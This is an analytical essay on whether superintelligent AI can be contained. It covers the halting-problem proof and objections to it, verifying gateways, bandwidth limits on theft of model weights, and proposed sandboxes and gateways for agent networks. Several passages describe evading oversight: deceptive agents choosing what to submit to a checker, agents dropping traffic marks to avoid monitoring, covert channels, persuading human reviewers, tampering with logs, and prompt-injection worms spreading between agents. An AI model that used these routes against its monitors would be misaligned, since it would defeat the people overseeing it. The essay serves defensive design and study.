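Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code, then runs forever if the algorithm predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such algorithm can exist.

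Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect judge of harm would also be a perfect checker of halting:

1. Let Harm(*R*, *D*) be an algorithm that takes a program *R* and its input *D*, and returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. It must always finish and always be right. Deciding this is the *harming problem*.
2. Let Control(*R*, *D*) be an algorithm that uses Harm to block *R* if it would harm people and allow it to run if it wouldn't. Doing both is what the paper calls containment.
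3. Assume, for the sake of contradiction, that Harm exists.
4. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
5. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is a pure computation with no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
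6. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with *T* and *I* as its input. The answer reveals whether *T* stops. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm solves the halting problem.
7. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

The proof requires only deciding whether HaltHarm would cause harm, not running it. To extend the result from programs in general to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and can perform at least one harmful action. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

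### Every program, or the one at the gate

The reduction is sound, but its core is not new. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, traces the argument to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953, Rice showed that if a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has it. The proof works equally well if "harms people" is replaced with "prints the word *banana*".

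CSER's main objection is that engineers have to judge particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Yampolskiy, who is far more pessimistic about controlling AI, also notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replied that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER seems right that being able to run any program isn't enough to make a machine's behaviour undecidable. People can work through any program with pencil and paper, but this hardly makes their behaviour unpredictable in principle. CSER's remedy is harder to apply to today's agents, though, because many of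 them write and run code as part of their work. A gateway can inspect each piece of code separately, but a deceptive agent could choose what to submit.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides from the code whether it may run. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some deliberately awkward ones, the obstruction named in the title was "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but less so about an agent trying to get something past the gatekeeper, since it wouldn't choose its programs at random.

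Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle a checker could work through every state they can reach. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that this would take a much larger computer, and checking that computer would take a still larger one. A more practical option is to apply the rule only to a program's first hour. A checker can then always determine whether the program breaks the rule, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must spend essentially the whole hour on some programs. Checking such a program before running it roughly doubles the total time if the program only computes something, but if it sends a letter to a stranger, the checker would also have to simulate the stranger.

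Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones daily without proof that no application will set off a disaster, and they don't claim that their result makes every program too dangerous to run. Programmers handle other incomputable problems, they note, by accepting approximate answers. At best, they write, a test for harm would have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They doubt that people's practical confidence in phones carries over to a superintelligence, but this doubt is a judgement about such machines and isn't part of the proof.

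### A gateway that refuses when in doubt

The proof uses a narrow definition of containment, under which control must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A switch that blocks everything would prevent all the harm but fail this definition. The argument starts by assuming a perfect box, and the question is then whether testers could decide when to let the AI out. The proof therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape from an air-gapped room, despite the paper's title.

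A gateway can avoid the theorem by dropping the requirement to allow everything harmless. It lets a program or message through only if it can verify within a fixed time that the item meets the rules. In *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the 2021 paper, Max Planck researcher Iyad Rahwan warns that nobody could tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had already stopped the AI. A time limit removes this uncertainty, because the gateway refuses anything it has not verified by the deadline.

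Melo and colleagues describe a similar design for a model that always finishes its computation. A judge program checks each output, and if the output fails, the system sends an approved dummy output instead. Every output the system sends therefore passes the judge's check, but the system takes longer and some of its answers are useless. An agent that runs in a loop may never finish, so they add a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps.

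A strict gateway, which refuses any message it cannot prove safe, will block some harmless ones, and engineering cannot entirely prevent this. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe, but nobody can currently prove it. Tests of up to a million steps all let the program through. A strict gateway would have to refuse it, even though it may be harmless.

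Watching a program can confirm that it has broken a prohibition, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Longer rules help, but any rulebook of *n* bits that makes no false approvals will fail to approve some compliant program of about *n* bits. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, similarly concludes that any fixed verifier for AI systems that makes no false approvals has a complexity threshold above which it can't certify compliant cases. Hasan suggests asking for a proof with each case. The agent would then have to find the proof, and the gateway would only have to check it.

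These results prove that some refusals will be wrong, but not how many. The organisation in the first section has 1,000 agents that send 50,000 messages a day. If 10 of those messages are harmful and the gateway can verify 95% of the harmless ones, it stops all 10 but also refuses about 2,500 harmless messages. The organisation's 200 people could review the refusals, about a dozen each per day, but they would then be reading the messages that the software couldn't verify, including the 10 harmful ones.

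Ordinary prose presents a difficulty before any of this mathematics applies. A gateway can verify that a message contains a number between 1 and 100, but it has no comparable test for whether a paragraph will mislead its reader, because nobody has written down a rule for that. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty with their design. A gateway that strictly refused whatever it couldn't verify would block nearly all prose.

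Most filters therefore block what looks harmful and let the rest through. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some specially constructed models, no efficient outside filter can tell all harmful inputs or outputs from harmless ones. They concede that these models may behave in contrived ways, so their result doesn't measure how often a filter fails on an ordinary model. It also assumes that an input filter must accept innocent requests with high probability, so it doesn't cover a filter that refuses everything either.

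### How much fits through a limit

A gateway can measure a message's size even if it can't judge its meaning. Each yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible replies, so twenty answers can select one option among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Those 20 bits would hold only two and a half characters of ordinary text, but used to choose from a list, they can identify one resident of a city of a million. Thirty-three answers could identify anyone on Earth, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

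Yampolskiy's precaution of shuffling the answers can reduce this sharply. If observers see only how many of the twenty answers were "yes", there are 21 possible results, or about 4.4 bits. But observers also can't tell which answer belongs to which question, so they lose most of the value of asking twenty questions.

Limits on larger volumes of outgoing data are meant mainly to prevent the theft of a model. Suppose the model's weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the gateway lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day. Removing the whole model would take 100 days. A 500-word message takes up 3,000 bytes, at six characters a word and one byte a character, so the same limit would allow about 3.3 million such messages a day, or more than 16,000 for each of the organisation's 200 people.

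A lower limit makes theft much slower but still leaves room for messages:

| Daily limit | Time to remove 1 terabyte | 500-word messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 3,333,333 |
| 10 megabytes | about 274 years | 3,333 |
| 600 kilobytes | about 4,600 years | 200 |
| 3 kilobytes | about 913,000 years | 1 |

A gateway that passes 600 kilobytes a day is far too slow for stealing the model, but an AI could still use it to write to each of the 200 people every day.

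The figure of 100 days in the top row holds only if the limit applies to all traffic combined. If each of 1,000 agents had its own allowance of 10 gigabytes, together they could remove the model in under two and a half hours. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the 100 days to 25. The delay protects the model only if somebody notices the traffic and stops it in time, which is easier if normal use stays well below the limit.

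The same arithmetic applies to the covert channels that Lampson thought were easier to limit than to close. At one bit per second, leaking a terabyte would take about 250,000 years, but leaking a 500-word message would take less than seven hours and a 256-bit encryption key just over four minutes.

Volume limits therefore protect well against bulk theft but hardly at all against persuasion, since even the 3-kilobyte limit allows a one-page letter every day.

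## Proposals for separate AI networks and gateways

The proofs do not rule out a boundary that lets useful traffic through and controls the rest imperfectly, and since 2025 several groups have proposed ways to build one. None of their proposals for separating whole networks of agents includes a test of whether the design would contain them. Existing experiments cover smaller parts, such as a queue for agent traffic, a message checker or the sandbox around a single agent.

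### Agent channels

Chan and colleagues proposed agent channels, which would give AI agents their own way into an existing service, such as a holiday-rental site. A channel could be a second interface, with a plain list of commands instead of the pages and buttons that people see. It could also be dedicated infrastructure, such as a block of internet addresses reserved for agents or separate systems for routing their traffic. Dedicated infrastructure would let a network operator cut agents off without help from each site, while a second interface would leave that decision to the site.

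A separate entrance for agents would have uses besides stopping worms. A site could count agents' purchases separately from people's, which would help economists measure agents' effect on the economy. It could apply rules that make sense only for agents, such as how to reverse an order the user never intended. It could also require an ID from every visitor, which is impractical at an entrance shared with ordinary programs because they have no IDs. A plain list of commands gives attackers fewer places to hide instructions than a web page does, though planted text would still work.

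Nothing forces an agent to use the channel meant for it. Chan and colleagues suggested attracting agents with generous limits on the number of requests, while keeping the limits at the human entrance strict. They also expected agents to prefer the agent channels because agents struggled with web pages built for people, but warned that this advantage might not last. These incentives should work on agents whose users want speed, but an agent trying to avoid monitoring has a reason to use the slower human entrance. Chan and colleagues accepted that monitoring a channel would miss whatever agents do outside it. They worried less about ordinary programs using the agent channel, since the agent rules would apply to them too.

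Nair and Kurup (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, tested something close to the infrastructure version, though they aimed to reduce delays, not to contain anything. Their router puts traffic marked as coming from an agent in its own priority queue, with a fixed maximum rate. It then compares each marked flow with the pattern expected of agents, such as how long the flow lasts and how steadily its packets arrive, and moves flows that don't fit into a slower queue. In a test on a real Linux kernel with synthetic traffic, the router caught all 20 impostors moving bulk data but missed six that copied the agents' pattern. With realistic network delays added, one of the timing measurements no longer distinguished agents from people.

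Nair and Kurup therefore rely mainly on the fixed rate limits, which apply no matter who the sender is. The impostors they describe pretended to be agents because marked traffic got priority. Containment has the opposite problem, because an agent could leave off the mark and pass as ordinary traffic, which this router doesn't check.

### Sandboxes with openings

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, proposes separating whole markets. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and classifies these economies by whether they were planned or grew on their own and by how permeable they are. It calls a fully impermeable sandbox "useless" because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. Chalmers had reached much the same conclusion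 about simulated worlds.

Tomašev and colleagues mainly worry that a crisis among agents could spread to everyone else. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers commonly attribute to automated trading programs far simpler than today's agents. They discuss a separate currency for agents as one remedy. If agents buy computing time and data from each other with credits, a collapse in the value of credits need not affect anyone's bank balance until somebody exchanges credits for money. The exchange would be a gateway, and they want regulation and some human oversight there. But a separate currency protects people only from financial losses. If a factory's agents buy its parts in the credit market, the factory could still run out of parts.

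No single company or government can set how permeable such an economy is, because that depends on everyone's choices. A bank that keeps its agents inside a sandbox achieves little if other banks' agents trade freely outside. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a large and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it. They think rules will probably differ by sector, and riskier sectors may require tests in a sealed sandbox first.

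In *Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December of that year, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with what agents might be able to do together. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a group of limited agents that pass tasks to one another. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. No developer would have built the combined system, so none would have tested it before release. They therefore want safeguards in the market where the agents interact, as well as in each agent.

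The first safeguard is *insulation*, which keeps the market apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways instead of browsing for it. A person would check code, payments and messages before they affected anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues call this a permeable sandbox, in which the designers define and monitor every input and output channel and control what passes through.

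The proposal would also divide the market into sub-markets to address unsanctioned coordination among agents. An agent in a sub-market for running code, for example, could call an agent in a sub-market that holds data only through a "high-friction, monitored gateway". The proposal also includes *circuit breakers*, automatic measures triggered by events such as a sudden increase in transactions between agents. The mildest would raise the cost of transactions or slow down a few agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity.

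Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it affects the real world, but any channel that lets it do so could also let dangerous capabilities out. They doubt that human review would be enough, because a very capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more than they could read. They recommend building and comparing prototypes, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control, but report no prototype of their own.

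### A personal broker and a sealed laboratory

Separation can also be much smaller in scale. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a message broker for all the agents that belong to one person. The agents could use it to exchange structured messages, hand each other work and share files that the owner has approved, but they could not read each other's complete memories, receive each other's credentials or change each other's permissions. This position paper from a company reports no working system.

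The owner could set each agent to one of seven states, from connected to fully isolated. Some of the states in between allow messages in only one direction, which is useful against worms. A receive-only agent can pick up malicious instructions but can't pass them to another agent, while a send-only agent can't pick them up from one. Military networks enforce such one-way rules in hardware, but Yang would enforce them in the broker and in network rules, so the separation would be logical rather than physical. Even a fully isolated agent could still talk to its owner, so the broker wouldn't limit what an agent could persuade its owner to do.

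Yang would also keep the rules where agents cannot edit them, under a separate administrative account and, for high-risk systems, on a separate machine or behind another security boundary. Agents could ask for permission, but the system would refuse a request if a rule were missing or a credential had expired. Newly created agents would stay in quarantine until activation, so that an agent could not build a network of helpers unnoticed.

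Another reason for AI laboratories to use isolation is to keep their models' weights from leaving. In 2024 the research institute RAND set out five security levels for protecting weights. The measures it discussed for the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable states, included completely isolated networks and physical limits on bandwidth to the outside. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. It reasoned that stealing such large files would produce unusual traffic, which its security systems could block. This account of the controls is Anthropic's own rather than the result of an outside test.

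Researchers also need to contain the dangerous agents they experiment with. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes how its researchers isolated their experiments. The agents ran in virtual machines, which are simulated computers, controlled by a program called a hypervisor. Before launching the agents, the researchers blocked outgoing server traffic except to approved destinations and stopped the web proxy from refreshing its stored pages from the internet. Each agent also needed a launch permit from a service that checked the containment.

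One experiment had to leave some network paths open. Its virtual machines could contact each other and reach the hypervisor for essential services, including the language model that each agent ran on. An agent can't work without its model, so a laboratory that isolates agents still has to protect their connection to the computer running the model.

### One message through a gateway

Suppose a hospital's stock-keeping agent sends an order for 400 boxes of gloves to a sales manager at a supplier. Its message has fields for the sender, recipient, item, quantity and delivery date, and a space for a note. Published designs contain all the checks described here, though not necessarily together or in this order.

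The gateway first checks the sender's identity. In *LLM-X* (2026), an exchange for messages between people's personal agents, every agent presents a token that works like a pass. This keeps out strangers, but anyone who steals the token can use it. *CoordX Types* (2026) describes an alternative in which the sender signs each entry and every party checks the signature for itself. Neither method detects whether the real stock-keeping agent has just read malicious instructions in a catalogue. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) adds that an agent with a valid identity may still exaggerate its abilities. An ID is also useful after an order is placed. If the stock-keeping agent had created a helper to place it, the kind of ID that Chan and colleagues propose could link the helper to that agent.

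A gateway can next check a message's format. LLM-X accepts set kinds of message, such as calls for offers, offers and acceptances. This approach is older than language models. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), an earlier standard called FIPA ACL gave messages formal fields for sender, receiver and content. A gateway can also check the order of events. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) places a small program between two negotiating agents. The program returns a message to its sender if, for instance, the message reveals a bid before bidding closes. For the glove order, a format check would reject words in the quantity field. It would not catch an order for 4,000 boxes instead of 400 unless somebody had set a maximum, and it could do very little about the note.

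The note needs a content check. Tran and colleagues propose fixed rules for clear-cut requests and a "semantic engine" for the rest. The engine checks whether a message suits the task, the agent's role and the sensitivity of the data, then allows it, blocks it, removes part of it or refers it to a person. If the note contained a patient's name, the engine could delete the name and let the order through. But the engine relies partly on context supplied by the agent, and Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker could manipulate this context, for example by having the agent claim that the supplier needs patients' names for a product recall.

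A gateway can enforce a rate limit without understanding the messages. If an agent normally sends 50 messages a day, a limit of 100 would stop it from sending 10,000, whether the cause was an attack or a programming error. A single harmful order would still get through. A flood from 1,000 agents that each sent 90 messages would too, unless the gateway also monitored the total, as the circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* would.

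Some orders then go to a person for release. A pharmacist who knows that the ward uses 40 boxes a month can spot a mistake that no rule covers. But it is hard to find enough time for these reviews. Suppose each one takes two minutes in the organisation with 1,000 agents, 200 people and 50,000 messages a day. If the gateway refers 1% of messages, the reviews take about 17 hours a day, or the full working time of two people. If it refers 10%, they take 167 hours, or the full working time of 21 people. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns of approval fatigue, and of users who grant more access than an agent needs to avoid being asked again. The reviewer is also reading text that the agent wrote, and may find it persuasive.

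The gateway should log every message and decision, including its refusals. A log can help people find the cause of a problem and prevent the next one, though it doesn't stop a harmful message as it passes through. In *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026) built a simulator in which agents surveyed a virtual environment together. They stored the resulting traffic in large matrices for monitoring. A record of contacts can show that the stock-keeping agent suddenly began writing to forty new addresses, but not why. The log also has to be out of the agents' reach. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger to which the system can only add entries, each linked mathematically to the one before, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

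Finally, the gateway delivers the order. It should send the exact version it checked, because if it only gave the agent permission to send, the agent could change the text afterwards. Once the message arrives, the hospital's gateway can't control whether the supplier forwards it or gives it to an agent of its own.

The sales manager's reply has to come back through the gateway, and Tran and colleagues expect incoming messages to be much harder to check. A malicious sender can avoid any channel that allows inspection, and hide or falsify the information the gateway needs. The researchers suggest that senders might attach verifiable labels agreed in advance, but leave this for future work.

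Tests of such gateways provide little evidence of how well they would withstand an attack. The LLM-X tests ran 5 to 12 agents for up to 12 hours and measured delay and the number of messages. The agents were simple Python programs instead of live language models.

### Worms and the value of one gate

A gateway doesn't have to be perfect to stop malicious text from spreading. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) recounts two early demonstrations. Morris II showed that self-copying instructions could spread through applications built on language models, and Prompt Infection showed that they could pass directly between agents. In *AgentWorm* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues found that such an attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on an isolated testbed and could travel through as many as five agents in succession.

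Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent software's built-in sandbox stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations they examined used effective controls. This is a strong argument for a shared gateway, because it protects agents even when their owners haven't changed any settings.

Suppose each infected agent sends the malicious text to four others before anyone notices, and half of them become infected, so each agent infects two more. If no agent receives the text twice, the worm reaches all 1,000 agents in nine rounds, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. If a gateway removes 60% of the infected messages, each infected agent infects only 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. The gateway would contain this worm even though it misses too many messages to guard a secret.

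This calculation assumes that the filter has a separate chance of catching each copy. Copies of a worm tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may miss them all. In the extreme case, the gateway completely stops six worms in ten and does nothing about the other four. Limits that don't depend on recognising the text are more reliable. If each agent could contact only one new agent before a review, each infected agent would infect 0.5 others, and the average outbreak would reach two agents in all. Sub-markets also help, because a worm that spreads through one group of 100 agents still has to get through a gateway to reach the next.

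A single gateway also lets people cut the connection in one place. In the example organisation, closing it would stop all permitted traffic between the agents and the staff at once, and nobody would have to find and cut 200,000 separate links.

Tomašev and colleagues argue more broadly that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable AI. Overseers can monitor and regulate the exchanges between agents, whereas the reasoning inside a single model is hard to inspect. This argument is plausible for trades with clear terms, such as a payment for an hour of computing time, but less convincing for long messages in ordinary language, because overseers would still have to work out what the agents meant.

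### Ways around the gate, and who controls it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* provides the most direct evidence that a gateway's coverage can be incomplete. It reports attacks on four widely used agent systems, mostly in their recommended default settings, and counts an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. One of the systems, NemoClaw, runs its agent in a sandbox behind a gateway that filters network traffic. Only NemoClaw stopped its agent from fetching arbitrary web pages, but all four systems let the agent send unauthorised messages, and three, including NemoClaw, let an attacker alter the log files.

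These results show that blocking one route out achieves little while another stays open. The researchers recommend applying the same controls to web browsing, email, messaging platforms, command-line tools and any extra software an agent installs. The results come from new products and one set of attacks, so they don't show that every gateway will fail.

A gateway designed to recognise agents by their behaviour would probably miss ordinary software written by those agents. An organisation can avoid this problem by restricting what each machine can contact. Tran and colleagues propose that agents start with no permission to contact anything, then receive narrow permissions that each specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. If the network rules cover the whole machine, they also block unapproved connections from programs the agent writes.

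This works only where one organisation controls the machines. Agents on the open internet run on hardware that belongs to many people, and a website's operator can't set the network rules on their computers. The operator can refuse visitors without a valid ID, but that would also block people and useful programs that don't have one. So the objection that agents can pass as software is much stronger against separating agents across the whole internet than against isolating one hospital's agents.

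Even within an organisation, fixed permissions suit predictable work best. Tran and colleagues point out that agents often create other agents and start using new tools during a task. An administrator who approves only what the task needed at the start will block some legitimate work, but approving everything it might need removes much of the protection.

Separation also adds expense and delay. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, users will choose agents without them. They propose safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more, which would work only if customers value the certificates. Another option is to reserve the strictest separation for the most dangerous uses. For example, a hospital might accept a two-minute delay before an agent changes a prescription, but not before it looks up a bus timetable.

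If all traffic passes through one gateway, a fault there can stop all of it. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (2025) warns that a central mediator can become a bottleneck or a single point of failure. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. During those hours, the organisation must either stop all 1,000 agents or let their messages through unchecked, and a hospital might find both options unacceptable.

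Tran and colleagues reduce this risk by placing a small gateway, which they call a sidecar, beside each agent. If one sidecar fails, only one agent loses its connection. The sidecars still receive their rules from a central system, which makes it possible to shut everything down quickly but also means that a mistaken or malicious rule could reach all of them.

Whoever runs a gateway also gains power over its users. The operator may be able to read their messages, learn what they buy and decide which agents can do business. *CoordX Types* points out that parties using LLM-X have to trust the gateway to check messages and apply the rules correctly. In CoordX, each party does the checking itself, so nobody has to trust a central operator, but there is also none to stop an outbreak. Outside audits and a choice of gateways could limit an operator's power without giving up central control, although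 somebody would have to close each additional gateway in an emergency.

### Open protocols and the pull towards connection

While researchers were designing these boundaries, companies were making it easier for agents to connect to tools, through protocols such as MCP, and to each other, through protocols such as A2A. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes these protocols as the "connective infrastructure" that could allow patchwork AGI to emerge. If they make agents very easy to connect, the network could grow faster than the safeguards the paper proposes.

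In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) see the same standards as the beginnings of an "authority layer" for the internet. Besides MCP and A2A, they mention proposals at the IETF, an internet standards body, for proving which agent is acting and who authorised it. They want people to be able to see and withdraw what they have delegated. They also want agents and platforms to remain compatible, so that nobody gets locked into one company's agent as their gateway to the internet.

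Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, wants to rebuild parts of the web for agents. In the undated company post *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe tools that would let agents read pages in a simpler format, use a site's functions directly and pay for what they use. They argue that an agent has a paying person behind it: "Block it and you block your customer." Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells services to the sites that agents visit. But a shop that turned agents away could well lose sales to one that let them in.

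A gateway could also use some of these tools. With Web Bot Auth, an agent proves its identity cryptographically, so a site can decide which agents to admit. WebMCP lets a site publish a list of the actions it offers agents, with a set format for requesting each one. These are the identity and format checks that the glove order went through. Another tool makes separation harder because it lets an agent present a token that vouches for a person. A site that knows a user can issue the anonymous token, and the user's agent can then present it at other sites.

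Galilee and colleagues say that Cloudflare "sits in the middle of all of this by design". They describe the company as neutral, and stress that the standards are open and that sites can choose other providers. Open standards make it easier to leave a provider, but one company could still carry so much of the traffic that its decisions about agents affect most of the web.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues against excluding agents indiscriminately. It would allow restrictions in proportion to demonstrated harm, and accepts that some online spaces may need to exclude agents entirely, for example if agents make them too fast for people to use. A site would therefore need a reason to restrict agents. Tran and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an agent needs permission before it can connect to anything. A hospital can adopt that rule for its own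 machines without asking anyone else. On the open web, each site that adopted it would lose visitors, and most of the benefit would depend on other sites doing the same.

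## The record of air-gapped networks before AI agents

Armies, intelligence services and power companies have kept some of their networks apart from the internet for decades, and attackers have spent years trying to get in. Designs for agent networks have no such record of real attacks.

Most of these networks are less isolated than the term "air gap" suggests. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) notes that many air-gapped devices still need to exchange some data with the outside. For example, a power station needs software updates, and a military headquarters needs weather reports. In *Birds of a Feather*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, Bachicha (2022) mentions that data can cross through a one-way device or by "sneakernet", which means carrying it by hand, as with the disk in Shirey's example.

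### Links that carry data one way

A *data diode* is a network device that can physically carry data in only one direction. One version uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't send anything back, whatever the software on either side does. A firewall can't guarantee this, because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software could change its rules.

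Ordinary communication is awkward across a diode because computers usually confirm that data has arrived, and no confirmation can return. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a guide from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells such equipment, describes the usual arrangement. A machine on the sending side ends the normal exchange and passes the data over, and a machine on the receiving side starts a new exchange with the recipient. If data is lost on the way, the receiver can't ask for it again.

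The protection depends on which way the diode points. If it points into a secret network, reports can come in but secrets can't leave through it. Under Bell–LaPadula, a formal model of military secrecy, information that cannot leave a system stays confidential even if an attacker has taken over its computers. If the diode points out of a power station, engineers elsewhere can watch the turbines, but nobody can use that link to send the turbines a command.

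Neither diode direction suits an AI system that has to answer questions. A diode pointing into the AI side would block both the answers and the model's weights, and one pointing out would let both leave. An outward diode works better for logs, because agents could add entries, including false ones, to a log on the far side but couldn't read or erase what had already arrived.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends data diodes for feeding logs into an isolated monitoring system. But NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, produced with agencies from six other countries, warns that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. Malicious files can pass through it as easily as harmless ones. NCSC also advises against building a two-way connection from two opposing diodes, with software on the trusted side reading whatever arrives. An attacker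 could send a malicious file through one diode and collect stolen data through the other.

A diode also controls only the link it sits on. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside an industrial network, which may not appear on the network diagram but is still a way in.

### Gateways between networks of different secrecy

Governments often need to move data between a secret network and a less secret one. They do this with *cross-domain gateways*, which officials call cross-domain solutions. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation, distinguishes three types:

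- An *access* gateway lets someone at a secret workstation use a computer on a less secret network. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down to that computer, and pictures of its screen come back.
- A *transfer* gateway moves data between the networks, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way.
- A *multi-level* gateway stores data with secrecy labels and controls access to it by label.

The access type is the most common. People could use something like it to read an AI's answers without letting any files across, but a persuasive answer is just as persuasive when it is shown as a picture.

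Suppose a secret network needs tomorrow's temperature from a public weather service. A machine on the public side rewrites the forecast in a fixed format, with a place code, a date and a temperature. A diode carries it across. Hardware on the other side checks the structure, for instance that the temperature field contains only digits and an optional minus sign. Software then checks the value and would reject, for example, a temperature of 900 degrees. If both checks pass, the gateway delivers the forecast.

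The hardware check comes first because software that interprets files often has flaws that a malicious file can exploit. NCSC counts an arrangement as cross-domain only if hardware at least verifies the structure of untrusted content before software on the trusted side reads it. Owl Cyber Defense adds that engineers should build each step independently, so that breaking one component doesn't defeat the rest, and that nothing should be able to bypass the checks.

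Such gateways suit data with a predictable form. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) lists among their uses the exchange of fixed-format messages between government and military systems. It also lists the transfer of business files, which are much harder to check.

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules through a strategy called Raise the Bar. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* says the strategy covers every gateway that protects the US government's classified information, and gateways sold for export. According to Adam, the Defense Department can generally deploy a gateway only if it is on an approved list. New and modified gateways must pass laboratory tests. Assessors then test each gateway where it will operate, and it must be reaccredited every year.

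Adam warns agencies that they have to patch and monitor a gateway for as long as it is in use. A new design takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so he advises agencies to buy an existing one if they can. Companies that add new tools to their agents every few weeks would find that pace hard to accept. They also can't copy the US rules, because NSA keeps the detailed standards on Intelink, a restricted government network.

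The UK used to assess gateways against 13 security principles, as UKAuthority reported in *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. In May 2026 NCSC issued new guidance with six design principles. It no longer recommends the old ones for new end-to-end designs, according to *Cyber security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) states that no single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk, and advises designers to start from the data that needs to move and the attacks they expect. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the resulting design as a pipeline whose steps build confidence in the data as it moves.

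The organisations with the most experience of gateways between separated networks treat them as part of a larger design and expect to keep repairing them. This is a reason for caution about proposals that put one gateway between the AI side and the human side.

Governments also have a reason to prefer a gateway to a complete air gap. Adam lists fewer leaks and malware infections from removable media among a gateway's benefits. Staff who need data from the other side and have no approved link will carry it over on a USB drive, possibly without anyone checking what else is on it.

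### How attackers got across

The breaches recounted in *Mind The Gap* (2024) include one from 2008, when malware called Agent.btz got into a classified US military network. By the Pentagon's later account, the infection began when someone plugged a flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The malware could copy itself onto other drives, which people then carried from machine to machine. The clean-up took more than a year. In the meantime the military banned removable drives, which blocked the malware's main route but also prevented a good deal of ordinary work. It allowed limited use of the drives again in 2010.

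Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, did physical damage by attacking the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The control systems had no internet connection, but the malware could travel on removable drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

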